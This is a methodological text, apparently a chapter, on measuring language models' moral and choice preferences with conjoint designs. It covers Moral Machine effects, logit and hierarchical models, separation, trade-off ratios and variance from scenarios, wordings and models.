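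A single model's answers can change with the role it is given, even though it has no population of respondents. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a progressive person, its preference for saving people of higher social status reversed. An average effect estimated under one prompt may therefore not hold when the prompt assigns the model a different identity.

### Average effects in 52 models

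*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) is the largest published comparison of individual effects. It estimates the nine Moral Machine effects for 52 models released in 2023 and 2024, all since superseded. Most models judged 50,000 scenarios, but many of the larger ones judged 10,000, and OpenAI's o1 judged 5,000 because of its cost.

| Preference for saving | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
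|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Women over men | 0.1–0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The ranges for people are rounded inconsistently in the article's text, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in the table may be due only to rounding. The exact values are in the article's supplementary table.

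Many of the models' effects were in the same direction as people's but much stronger. An effect of 0.9 for humans over pets means the model saves the humans about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for an effect of 0.6. But some effects were in the opposite direction to people's. Claude 3 Opus and two related models favoured passengers over pedestrians (−0.4), less fit people over fit ones (about −0.5) and people of lower status over those of higher status (−0.3).

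Updates to a model could also change its effects substantially. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash had an effect of −0.7 for pedestrians over passengers, while a later version had +0.7. GPT-3.5's preference for the lawful fell from 0.7 in March 2023 to about zero in later versions. With thousands of scenarios per model, chance cannot explain changes this large, but a change in how the model responds to the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" might. Ahmad and Takemoto used the same prompts as the 2023 study that Oh and Demberg criticised, so some of their estimates may partly reflect a preference for one of the labels.

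The direction of an effect is generally easier to reproduce than its size. Hung and colleagues asked five models to imitate the human respondents in six published conjoint studies on political topics. The models often matched the direction of the human effects, but in most comparisons fewer than 70 per cent of the models' estimates fell inside the human confidence intervals. The models in Ahmad and Takemoto's study answered without imitating anyone, but both sets of results show that agreement on direction can reveal little about agreement on size.

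Anyone who combines these results with other studies needs to check that the effects are defined the same way. Positive values mean a preference for women, pedestrians and staying on course in Ahmad and Takemoto's study, but for men, passengers and swerving in Takemoto's 2026 study of 75 configurations. Awad and colleagues calculated the published human effect of social status only from comparisons between homeless people and executives, although the website's status scenarios also showed criminals, doctors and pregnant women. A model's effect is comparable only if the researcher restricts its scenarios in the same way.

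The explanation from the running example only partly applies to GPT-4o's age effect, which was 0.2 compared with 0.5 for people. The Moral Machine's age scenarios always have equal numbers on both sides, so number cannot have decided those choices. Testing these factors in separate scenarios also explains how GPT-4 could have effects above 0.9 for both species and number, which would be impossible in a balanced design that varied all the factors together. But the law and the position of the groups still vary in the age scenarios, and GPT-4o responded strongly to both, so they may have reduced the effect of age. Recalculating the age effect using only scenarios in which both groups are pedestrians and there are no crossing signals would test this. If GPT-4o's effect stayed near 0.2 while people's stayed near 0.5, the law and the presence of passengers could not explain the difference.

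## Estimating utility weights with a conditional logit

In the running example, the model usually chooses based on number, so age can change the probability only slightly. A conditional logit estimates how much each factor adds to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. A strong preference about number therefore does not, by itself, shrink the estimated weight of age.

### From random utility to the logit formula

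In a random utility model, a respondent gives every option a score and picks the option with the highest one. Economists call the score utility, even when the choice brings the respondent no benefit. The utility of option j is

U_j = V_j + ε_j, where V_j = β₁x_j1 + β₂x_j2 + …

Each x codes a feature of the option as a number, such as 1 for the younger group and 0 for the older, and each β is a utility weight. The noise term ε_j stands for everything else that affects the answer.

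Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) introduced the conditional logit, which assumes that the noise terms are independent and follow an extreme-value, or Gumbel, distribution. The probability that a noise term is below e is exp(−exp(−e)). When the scale is 1, the distribution's variance is π²/6 (TFResource, *The Multinomial Logit Model*), so its standard deviation is about 1.28. A utility weight of 0.6 is therefore a little under half a standard deviation of the noise.

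The logit formula follows in a few steps. Suppose the noise for option i takes the value e. Option i then beats option j if ε_j is below V_i − V_j + e, which has probability exp(−exp(−(V_i − V_j + e))). Because the noise terms are independent, the probability that i beats all the others is the product of these terms. Averaging that product over every possible e, with the substitution t = exp(−e), leaves the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Here K is the sum of exp(V_j − V_i) over all the options, including i itself. Hence

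P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j).

With two options, this becomes

log-odds of A = V_A − V_B = β₁(x_A1 − x_B1) + β₂(x_A2 − x_B2) + …

Only differences between the options affect the predicted choice. The manual for Stata's *cmclogit*, a command that fits the model, distinguishes features that vary between options from those that vary only between cases. If a scenario takes place in a hospital, both options share that setting, so it cancels out. The setting can still affect the choice if it changes another weight, such as the weight on age, or if it has a separate coefficient for each option. In the narrow sense, a multinomial logit uses only case-level predictors, with separate coefficients for each outcome, like the model of yes, no and refusal described earlier. Many authors also use the name for the conditional logit.

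The weights also depend on the spread of the noise. If the noise and every weight doubled, all the probabilities would stay the same. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* points out that the data identify only the product of the scale and each weight, so researchers usually set the scale to 1. This makes weights from different datasets hard to compare.

### The weights in the running example

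Taking the log-odds of the shares in the running example gives this table.

| Number favours | Age favours | Law favours | People: log-odds of saving A | Model: log-odds of saving A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| A | A | B | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| A | B | A | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| A | B | B | 0.0 | 1.2 |

For each factor, the difference between the options is +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. Moving the advantage from B to A therefore changes the log-odds by twice the factor's weight. When number and law both favour A, making A the younger group raises people's log-odds from 0.8 to 2.0 and the model's from 3.6 to 4.8. Both increases are 1.2, so the weight of age is 0.6 in both cases. The same calculation for the other factors gives:

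| Utility weight | Number | Age | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

On this scale, the model gives age exactly the same weight as people do, although the average effect of age on its choices is only about a third as large. When the other two factors conflict and only age changes, an increase of 1.2 in the log-odds raises the choice probability from 0.50 to 0.77 for people, but only from 0.77 to 0.92 for the model.

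Such a comparison requires the same coding in both datasets. Coding each factor as 1 or 0, as in the earlier linear regression, gives a weight of 1.2 for age instead of 0.6. Rounding can also distort the comparison when a share is close to 0 or 1. A share reported as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to log-odds from 4.2 to 5.3.

### Fitting the weights to answers

Real answers rarely fit a weighted sum exactly, so researchers choose the weights that make the observed answers most probable. For two options, they maximise the log-likelihood

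Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the respondent chose A and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability of A predicted by the logit formula. Helveston (2022), in *logitr*, notes that this function is concave when utility is a weighted sum with fixed weights. It has no false peaks, so any sound program should reach the same answer.

Researchers can add a constant α to the log-odds of choosing the first option to allow for a preference for that position. If α is 0.5, the model chooses the first option in 62 per cent of otherwise even choices. But if the log-odds are already 4.8, the constant only raises the probability from 0.992 to 0.995. The constant therefore poorly describes a model that sometimes picks the first option regardless of content. Such a model would still sometimes pick it when everything else strongly favoured the other option, and fitting the logit to those answers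 would shrink all the weights.

### Putting token probabilities into the likelihood

The same log-likelihood works if y is a token probability between 0 and 1, and the model is then a fractional logit. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, developed the method to model the share of a firm's employees who join its pension plan. They showed that the estimates approach the true weights as the data grow, provided that the logit formula gives the correct average outcome for each combination of features, however the outcomes are distributed around that average. Sun and Zhang used token probabilities in place of choices, in a version extended to three options, to estimate their price weight for nappies.

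Fitting a linear regression to the log-odds of each probability instead fails when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, as it was for about 40 per cent of Papke and Wooldridge's pension plans. It also estimates a different average. Suppose a model saves A with probability 0.50 under one wording and 0.99 under another. The average probability is 0.745, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.91. Small differences near certainty also have a large influence, because the gap between 0.999 and 0.9999 is as large in log-odds as the gap between 0.50 and 0.91.

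Token probabilities do need different standard errors. The usual formula assumes that each outcome varies as much as a single yes-or-no answer, with variance p(1 − p), whereas token probabilities normally vary much less around the prediction. Papke and Wooldridge recommend a robust variance,

A⁻¹BA⁻¹.

For the logit, A is the sum over scenarios of p(1 − p) times the products of the feature differences. B is the same sum with the squared error (y − p)² in place of p(1 − p). If the running example's shares were token probabilities, every error and every robust standard error would be zero. With real token probabilities, the remaining errors measure how far the answers depart from a weighted sum. Researchers should check that their software accepts fractions, because Papke and Wooldridge found that some programs at the time converted them to zeros and ones without warning.

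### Softmax sampling has the same form

For a language model that answers with one token, the logit formula is exact. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, make this point in a study of investment choices. The rule that turns a model's raw token scores u_i, called logits, into probabilities is the softmax function,

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

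where τ is the temperature. This is the conditional logit formula with V_i = u_i/τ. Sampling from it is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise multiplied by τ to every score and picking the highest total, so the temperature is the scale of the noise. In a study of people, Gumbel noise is an assumption about something nobody can observe. Here it follows from the way the program draws the token.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. They assumed that utility was the expected return minus a penalty for risk, and used two estimators:

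- For seven open models, they read the raw scores of the labels A and B and regressed the gap between them on the differences in return and risk. They showed each pair of portfolios in both orders and took half the difference between the two gaps, which removes a constant preference for one label. If the gap in favour of A is 1.7 in one order and −0.7 after the swap, the content contributes 1.2 and the position 0.5. Temperature plays no part, because the program applies it after the model has produced the scores.
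- For five commercial models, they sampled 20 answers to each pair in each order at temperature 1 and estimated the weights by maximum likelihood. This method recovers each weight divided by the temperature.

All twelve models were risk averse. Buchanan and Foster checked the first estimator against a known answer by training one small model to have a risk aversion of 0.0045. The estimate on new portfolios was 0.00456.

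The conditional logit's substantive assumption is that the gap between two options' scores is a weighted sum of their feature differences, with the same weights in every scenario. Sampling through a softmax doesn't show that a language model meets this assumption, because any set of positive probabilities fits the softmax formula if each score is set to τ ln P(i). For example, a model that considered age only when the groups were equal in size would still sample its answers through a softmax. McFadden warned in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that researchers can use, or misuse, the logit formula without any theory of choice behind it.

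Buchanan and Foster tested whether their models chose as if they had a stable utility function, with mixed results. Every model preferred a portfolio that was better on both return and risk, and the models seldom preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the odds between the original two, which a conditional logit with fixed weights does not allow. On an index where 1 means no change and 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds, the models' averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

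Their robustness checks give more direct evidence against an exact weighted sum. They estimated the weights for the open models on pairs chosen for statistical precision, and again on random pairs. The weight of expected return was between 7 and 47 per cent higher on the random pairs. These estimates use the raw scores, which involve no sampling, so an exact weighted sum would have produced the same weight both times. The ratio between the weights of risk and return changed by only 12 per cent at most. A weighted sum can thus be a useful approximation to relative priorities even when it gets the strength of particular preferences wrong.

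The exact match with the logit formula also applies only to a single token. If a model reasons first, its choices over many runs follow an average of many logit probabilities, which generally does not have the logit form. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason, the position constant grew in absolute size for all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63.

### When a factor predicts every answer

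Suppose a model saves the larger group in all 100 scenarios of a study where the groups always differ in size. The average effect of number is 1, but its utility weight has no finite estimate because the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows, a problem called separation. A weight of 5 gives each observed answer a probability of 0.993, and a weight of 10 gives it 0.99995. Separation also makes the weight of age impossible to estimate, because any finite value fits the answers equally well when number determines every choice.

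Software may not report the problem. It may stop at its step limit and print the weight it has reached with a very large standard error. In this example, a program that stopped at a weight of 10 would report a standard error of about 15, and one that stopped at 15 would report about 180. Someone who looked only at statistical significance would find no detectable effect of number, even though number had decided every answer. Other signs are predicted probabilities of 0 or 1 and weights that keep growing when the program is allowed more steps.

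Small samples and low temperatures make separation more likely. If researchers asked the model in the running example each of the eight cases once, there would be a 46 per cent chance that it saved the larger group every time. Near temperature zero, it would always do so, because its log-odds of saving the larger group are positive in every case.

One remedy is to penalise large weights. A common version, Firth's method, estimates the weight as ln(2N + 1) when a single two-level factor predicts all N answers. That is 5.3 for 100 answers and 7.6 for 1,000. A Bayesian analysis with a weak prior also produces a finite weight. With a normal prior centred on zero, the most probable weight after 100 answers is about 4.9 if the prior's standard deviation is 2.5, and 6.0 if it is 5. These figures partly reflect the sample size and the researcher's assumptions, so presenting any of them as the model's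 true weight is misleading. A lower limit is easier to defend. After 100 identical answers, we can be 95 per cent confident that the model saves the larger group at least 97 per cent of the time, which means a weight of at least 3.5.

Collecting more informative answers is better still, if the budget allows. The researcher can set five people against four instead of one, include groups of equal size, or give the smaller group every other advantage. Buchanan and Foster show that an answer's information about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), so one answer to an evenly balanced choice is as informative as about 25 answers to a choice the model makes the same way 99 per cent of the time. They suggest starting with a broad set of scenarios and adding more where the first estimates predict a close choice. Token probabilities can also help when a model gives A in every sample. Its probability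 of A may be 0.9995, for example, which corresponds to log-odds of 7.6.

### GPT-4's choices between passengers and pedestrians

Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with their 13,122 driving scenarios, which varied the number, age, sex and risk of death of both passengers and pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Mistral-Large and GPT-4o mini saved the pedestrians every time, so a binary logit could not converge for either. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o varied too little for any estimate to be significant. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted the logit only to GPT-4's choices, which left the language models with the strongest preferences out of the results. Even the scenarios most favourable to the passengers had six passengers, each with a 60 per cent risk of death, and two pedestrians with a 40 per cent risk. A bus with thirty passengers and a single pedestrian might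 have produced more variation.

These are some of the estimated coefficients for the log-odds that GPT-4 saved the passengers:

| Feature | Passengers | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| One more person | 0.53 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| All aged 5 to 29, compared with none | 2.19 | −0.60 |
| All female, compared with none | 1.16 | −0.77 |
| Number multiplied by risk of death | 0.24 (not significant) | −0.78 |

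GPT-4 seems to have responded to the number of pedestrians and the number of passengers to a similar extent. Xu and colleagues conclude that the number of pedestrians did not significantly affect its choices, but they misread the coefficients. Because the logit model also includes the number of pedestrians multiplied by their risk of dying, −0.08 is the effect of adding a pedestrian who has no risk of dying, and no scenario included one. At a 60 per cent risk, another pedestrian lowers the log-odds of saving the passengers by about 0.55, while another passenger at a 40 per cent risk raises them by about 0.63. In their decision tree, a method that predicts the answers by splitting the scenarios into groups, expected pedestrian deaths was also the most important variable for GPT-4.

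The model's constant of −10.1, which they interpret as a built-in preference for pedestrians, describes a scenario with no people in it. A fairer test is to use the model to predict GPT-4's choice between two groups of four with the same mix of age and sex and a 60 per cent risk on each side. GPT-4 would save the passengers in 0.4 or 5.5 per cent of cases, depending on how the pedestrians were crossing. That is still a very strong preference, but its cause is unclear because the pedestrians always survived in the option labelled "Case 1", which always came first and always had the car swerve into a barrier. The constant therefore combines the preference for pedestrians with any preference for the label, the position or swerving.

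The effect of the crossing law is uncertain for a different reason. Xu and colleagues describe the variable in two conflicting ways. Its coefficient is 2.66, a large increase in the log-odds of saving the passengers. When they introduce the logit, they describe the variable as whether the pedestrians were jaywalking, which would make the coefficient sensible. But when they explain the decision tree, they say that high values mean the pedestrians were law-abiding. On that coding, GPT-4 would have been more willing to hit people who were crossing legally.

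### Trade-off ratios

Dividing one utility weight by another gives a trade-off ratio. In the running example, age counts 0.6 times as much as number for people and 0.2 times as much for the model. The law counts 0.4 times as much as number for both. The unknown scale multiplies both weights in a ratio and cancels out, so changing the temperature does not change these figures if the model answers with a single token. People and the model had equal utility weights for age, but the ratio of age to number is three times as large for people. Choosing between these two comparisons requires knowing whether the model has different priorities or is just more decisive.

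If number enters the model as a count of lives, the ratio is measured in lives. In Xu and colleagues' results, making all the passengers young instead of none raises the log-odds by 2.19, as much as adding about 3.5 passengers with a 40 per cent risk of death.

A ratio needs its own interval. If a is the weight on top, n is the weight below and r = a/n, the delta method gives an approximate variance of

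[Var(a) − 2r Cov(a, n) + r² Var(n)] / n².

Suppose the running example's human weights for age and number were uncorrelated and each had a standard error of 0.1. Their ratio of 0.6 would then have a standard error of 0.12 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.37 to 0.83.

This approximation is poor when the weight in the denominator could be close to zero. If the numerator is 1.0 and the denominator 0.2, with the same standard errors, the ratio is 5 and the delta method gives an interval from about 0 to 10. Fieller's method, which finds all the ratios compatible with the two estimates, gives 2.4 to 250. The safest denominator is therefore the weight of a factor that clearly matters to every respondent. Helveston's software can estimate the ratios directly as part of the model, but the likelihood may then have several peaks, so the researcher should try different starting values.

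In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used trade-off ratios to study how models choose hotel rooms for a user. They generated 240 pairs of rooms with different views, floors, services, cancellation terms and prices, and asked for one choice per pair at temperature 0. Dividing each feature's weight by the weight of price, and reversing the sign, gives the extra amount the model would pay for that feature. They compared the results with estimates for hotel guests from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues. The table gives each model's results in Hong Kong dollars, before and after swapping the order of the two rooms.

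| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511, then 193 | 116, then 365 | 264, then 241 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874, then 1,529 | 1,349, then 1,473 | 849, then 725 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616, then 1,234 | 712, then 747 | 439, then 403 |

All three models valued the view less than people did and valued club access and free cancellation more. Some of these differences came from the wording. When Reusens and colleagues removed a phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club, the value of club access fell by almost half for every model. A moral scenario that describes the children in more detail than the adults could inflate the weight of age in the same way.

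The study also shows how ratios and logits fail. When the prompt said the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheaper room, so separation made the weights impossible to estimate. When the user was on a business trip paid for by an employer, the same model's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562 a night, although the most expensive room cost HK$3,200. Such a large figure suggests that the weight of price was close to zero, and the exact amount has no useful interpretation.

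Because the models ran at temperature 0, the noise in these logits does not come from sampling. Reusens and colleagues treat it as variation between the pairs of rooms that the listed features do not explain. A language model that followed a weighted sum perfectly would produce separation. The ratios between its weights could still be narrowed down, because only some ratios would reproduce every choice. The size of a weight estimated at temperature 0 therefore shows how consistently the weighted sum predicts the answers, and it is not comparable with the size of a weight estimated at temperature 1.

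### Ordinal models for ratings

Ratings can also provide utility weights. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, counts a survey answer from 1 to 5 as a discrete choice, but an ordinary multinomial logit would ignore the order of the numbers. An ordinal logit assumes that the respondent forms a score V + ε for the case and gives a higher rating each time the score passes another threshold. The log-odds of a rating above k are

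V − c_k,

where c_k is the threshold between k and k + 1, and V is again a weighted sum of the features.

For example, suppose a model rates an act as wrong, unclear or acceptable, with thresholds at −1 and 1. If V is 0, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. A feature with a weight of 0.6 changes them to 0.17, 0.43 and 0.40. The researcher does not have to assume that the steps from wrong to unclear and from unclear to acceptable are the same size. A model that rates every act more generously than people do can have the same weights as they do but lower thresholds.

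The ordinal logit assumes that a feature shifts the log-odds equally at every threshold. To check this, the researcher can fit a separate binary logit at each threshold and compare the weights. If a feature makes acts less likely to be rated wrong but no more likely to be rated acceptable, a single weight will hide this. Separation can occur here too, for example when a model gives its lowest rating to every act that breaks the law. If token probabilities are available for the ratings, the researcher can use them in place of the recorded answers in the likelihood, with robust standard errors as before.

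## Modelling variation across scenarios, wordings, people and models

The standard error of a factor weight depends on how many independent answers a study has. In a survey, each new respondent adds some independent information. When one language model gives all the answers, it is less clear what counts as an independent answer.

### How many independent answers a study has

Suppose a researcher puts 100 scenarios to a model and samples 100 answers to each. Answers to the same scenario resemble one another, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much. It is the share of the variance in the answers that lies between scenarios. It would be 0 if the scenario made no difference, and 1 if the model always gave the same answer to the same scenario. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula, which *GYROval* applies to tests of language models, gives the cost of this resemblance:

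design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of answers per scenario. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. With ρ at 0.5, 100 scenarios give these results:

| Answers per scenario | Total answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 |
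| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 |

The 10,000 answers carry about as much information as 198 independent ones, and further sampling could not raise that number above 200. Treating them all as independent gives a standard error about seven times too small. Errors of this kind occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, cites a finding from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

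The correlation varies widely, so it has to be estimated from the data. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation shift a model's judgements, found that items accounted for only 6.6 per cent of the variance. At that level, the 10,000 answers would be equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones. At temperature zero, ρ is close to 1, and they would be equivalent to about 100.

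Some of the correlation may also come from the factors. In the running example, ρ is about 0.71 among scenarios in which age favours A, but only because those scenarios differ in number and law. A regression can adjust for these differences, and only the correlation that remains matters for a factor weight.

### What each source of variation limits

Scenarios are only one of the things that a researcher could have chosen differently. Each source of variation limits a different conclusion:

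| Source of variation | Conclusion that requires several of them |
|---|---|
| Sampling runs | How often the model saves A in one exact scenario |
| Wordings | That the weight does not depend on how the researcher phrased the question |
| Scenarios | That the weight applies to other dilemmas of the same kind |
| Personas | That the weight holds whatever identity the prompt assigns |
| Models | That the weight is typical of language models |

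A simplified version of a formula from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows why one source cannot stand in for another. If one model answers S scenarios in each of W wordings, R times each, the variance of its average answer is

V_scenario/S + V_wording/W + V_scenario×wording/(SW) + V_run/(SWR).

The third term measures how the effect of the same change of wording varies across scenarios. Adding runs reduces only the last term, and adding scenarios does not reduce the second.

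The same reasoning applies to a factor's effect. Suppose the average effect of age varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.04. A study with one wording and 10,000 scenarios has a standard error of about 0.01, but its true error in estimating the average over wordings is about 0.04. A nominal 95 per cent interval would contain that average only 37 per cent of the time. With a million scenarios, the interval would be a tenth as wide and would contain the average 4 per cent of the time. Messing found the same pattern in simulations, with the usual intervals becoming less reliable as the number of items grew. Dividing the original 10,000 scenarios among ten wordings would reduce the true error to 0.016 without adding any scenarios.

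The largest source of variance depends on the task. When Messing used several language models to judge whether chatbot replies were safe, the choice of judge contributed 44 per cent of the variance in the average rating. Wording contributed less than 0.5 per cent by itself, but another 12 per cent came from wordings that affected some judges more than others. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, differences between questions were the largest source of variance, and wording contributed under 3 per cent. *Measured or Real?* (2026) found that the prompt mattered more when measuring how hard individual test questions are for a model. A single prompt configuration gave a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 means no measurement error, while averaging over 32 configurations gave at least 0.85 for every model that performed above chance. Nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown for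 moral factor weights, so a small pilot with several templates and wordings is a sensible first step.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings to show how to plan these numbers. A single rating has a reliability of 0.74. Repeating it five times with the same prompt and model raises this only to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real models.

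### Why scenarios should usually count as a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised the common practice of drawing conclusions about language in general from statistical tests that allowed only for the choice of people, not the choice of words. If people read twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs, researchers would conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs, even though another twenty nouns might have given the opposite result. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made the same argument in 2012 about social psychology, where the stimuli are often photographs or short stories. They showed that ignoring variation between stimuli produces false positives, and that recruiting more participants makes the problem worse.

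The argument applies to moral stories. Suppose a researcher compares five stories that involve personal force with five that do not, and the share of "permissible" answers varies among stories of the same kind with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.13, even if each story's share is known almost exactly from a million people or samples.

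The alternative is to restrict the claim to the cases tested. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the larger set of questions they represent. The second has a wider confidence interval, so two models can differ significantly on the test without differing significantly on the larger set. A researcher interested only in the eight cases of the running example can treat them as fixed and answer the question by repeated sampling.

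Treating scenarios as random means assuming that they come from some population. For scenarios generated by a program, that population is the program's own distribution. Twenty stories taken from psychology papers have no clear population, and statistical analysis cannot establish that they resemble the dilemmas a model will face in use. A random-effects analysis is still better than a fixed-effects one for drawing conclusions about other stories, because it at least accounts for the variation among these twenty.

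### A hierarchical logit

A hierarchical logit lets the utility weights vary between groups of answers and estimates how much they vary. Suppose a study uses several scenario templates, such as a car with failed brakes, a burning building and a shortage of medicine, and varies number, age and law within each. It also phrases the question in several ways. For template s and wording w,

log-odds of A = α + a_s + b_w + Σ_k (β_k + u_ks + v_kw) x_k.

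Here x_k is +1 or −1, as in the conditional logit, and β_k is the factor's average utility weight. The random intercepts a_s and b_w account for a general leaning towards option A in a particular template or wording. The random slopes u_ks and v_kw let each factor's weight differ between templates and wordings. If the average weight of age is 0.6 and its deviation in the medicine template is 0.3, age has a weight of 0.9 there. All the deviations for one template come from a joint normal distribution centred on zero, and those for a wording come from another. Each distribution has its own standard deviations and correlations, which the researcher estimates along with the average weights.

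In the human data, person j adds an intercept and slopes:

log-odds of A = α + a_s + c_j + Σ_k (β_k + u_ks + t_kj) x_k.

The wording terms disappear if everyone read the same text. The slopes t_kj describe how far each person's weights depart from the average.

Many published analyses include random intercepts but no random slopes, which can make a factor weight look far too precise. Suppose the age weight varies across 20 templates with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the study has enough answers to bring the ordinary standard error down to 0.02. Variation between templates contributes 0.3/√20, or 0.067, so the correct standard error is about 0.07. Random intercepts do not fix this, because they account only for a template's overall leaning towards one option, and a template without any such leaning can still make age matter more. Random slopes can also be used to estimate how much the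 weight would vary in new templates. With an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, it would usually lie between 0 and 1.2.

### Partial pooling and priors

A hierarchical model moves each template's estimate towards the average across templates, which is called partial pooling. When there are few answers per template, this gives less noisy estimates than fitting each template separately, while still allowing for real differences that a single estimate would hide. If the true values have a standard deviation of τ across templates and a template's separate estimate has a standard error of s, the pooled estimate is τ²/(τ² + s²) times as far from the average as the separate one.

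For example, the average age weight might be 0.6, with τ = 0.3. If the medicine template's few answers give a weight of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.6, the share is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2, so the pooled weight is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78. If many more answers gave the same 1.5 with a standard error of 0.1, the share would be 0.9 and the pooled weight 1.41. Pooling also helps when separation occurs in a single template, because the other templates keep its pooled weight from becoming extreme.

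The amount of pooling depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a few groups. In Kishore's simulated data, the variance between three models was estimated at 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. For example, the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives τ a 95 per cent chance of being below about 1. This prior still allows large differences, because at a τ of 1, a factor with no average effect would typically move the probability of a choice between 0.27 and 0.73 within one template. With only three or four wordings, the result will depend on the prior, so it is worth repeating the analysis with a different one. Writing ten wordings takes little effort and reduces this dependence.

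### Crossed groups and clustered standard errors

Two groupings are crossed when members of one occur with many members of the other, as when each person judges many scenarios and many people judge each scenario. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used a crossed design to test whether emotional passages with no moral relevance change a model's answers. They placed each of ten unpleasant, ten neutral and ten pleasant passages before every scenario. In scenarios with one clearly better option, unpleasant passages lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing that option by an average of 30 percentage points. Compared with neutral passages, however, the largest drop for any model was only 9 points, so much of the change may come from adding any text. Pairing the 687 scenarios with the unpleasant passages gives almost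 7,000 combinations, but a conclusion about unpleasant text in general rests on only ten examples of it. An analysis therefore needs random effects for both scenarios and passages.

Clustered standard errors are a simpler remedy. The researcher fits an ordinary regression, then calculates standard errors that allow any pattern of correlation within each scenario. This is enough when the data have one main grouping with many groups, and the researcher doesn't need to estimate how the weights differ between groups. AMEL fitted both a mixed model and a regression with errors clustered by item, and every main result matched in sign and significance. Clustering by scenario also accounts for variation in a factor's effect across scenarios, which a mixed model with only random intercepts leaves out.

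Clustered standard errors become unreliable with few groups. GYROval cites a common minimum of about 50 and reports that, on panels of 11 to 20 language models, tests designed to have a 5 per cent false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that clustered standard errors performed poorly in small samples and that a Bayesian model with a term for each group did better. The hierarchical logit would therefore suit a study with 20 templates and 5 wordings better. If a program generates a new scenario for every answer, scenarios need no clustering, but the results still depend on the wording of the prompt.

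### Whether one model can be a group of respondents

Economists often fit a mixed logit, a conditional logit whose weights vary between respondents. In a survey of 1,000 people, this variation represents differences in people's values, because each person brings much the same values to every question. A single language model provides no such group of respondents, so Reusens and colleagues rejected the mixed logit for their hotel study, in which every answer came from the same model with the same settings.

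Some studies number the runs and treat each number as a respondent. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) did this for judgements about "if" statements. When its models let the effects vary, the fits became singular, meaning that the data could not support all that variation. That is unsurprising if each answer came from a separate conversation. The seventh run of one scenario has nothing in common with the seventh run of another except its number, so the true variance between such "respondents" is zero. But if a conversation contains several scenarios, earlier answers can influence later ones, and a random effect for each conversation would make sense.

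The weights of one model can still vary between templates and wordings, and a mixed logit over those groups is the hierarchical logit above. Researchers can also treat each language model as one respondent, as *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does. The variation can then be interpreted, but it describes a set of commercial and research products that nobody drew at random. Messing prefers to treat models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. Kishore accepts treating them as fixed or random, provided that the claim matches the choice. In the simulated data, the reliability of ratings from four prompts and three models rises from 0.93 to 0.98 when the claim covers only those three models.

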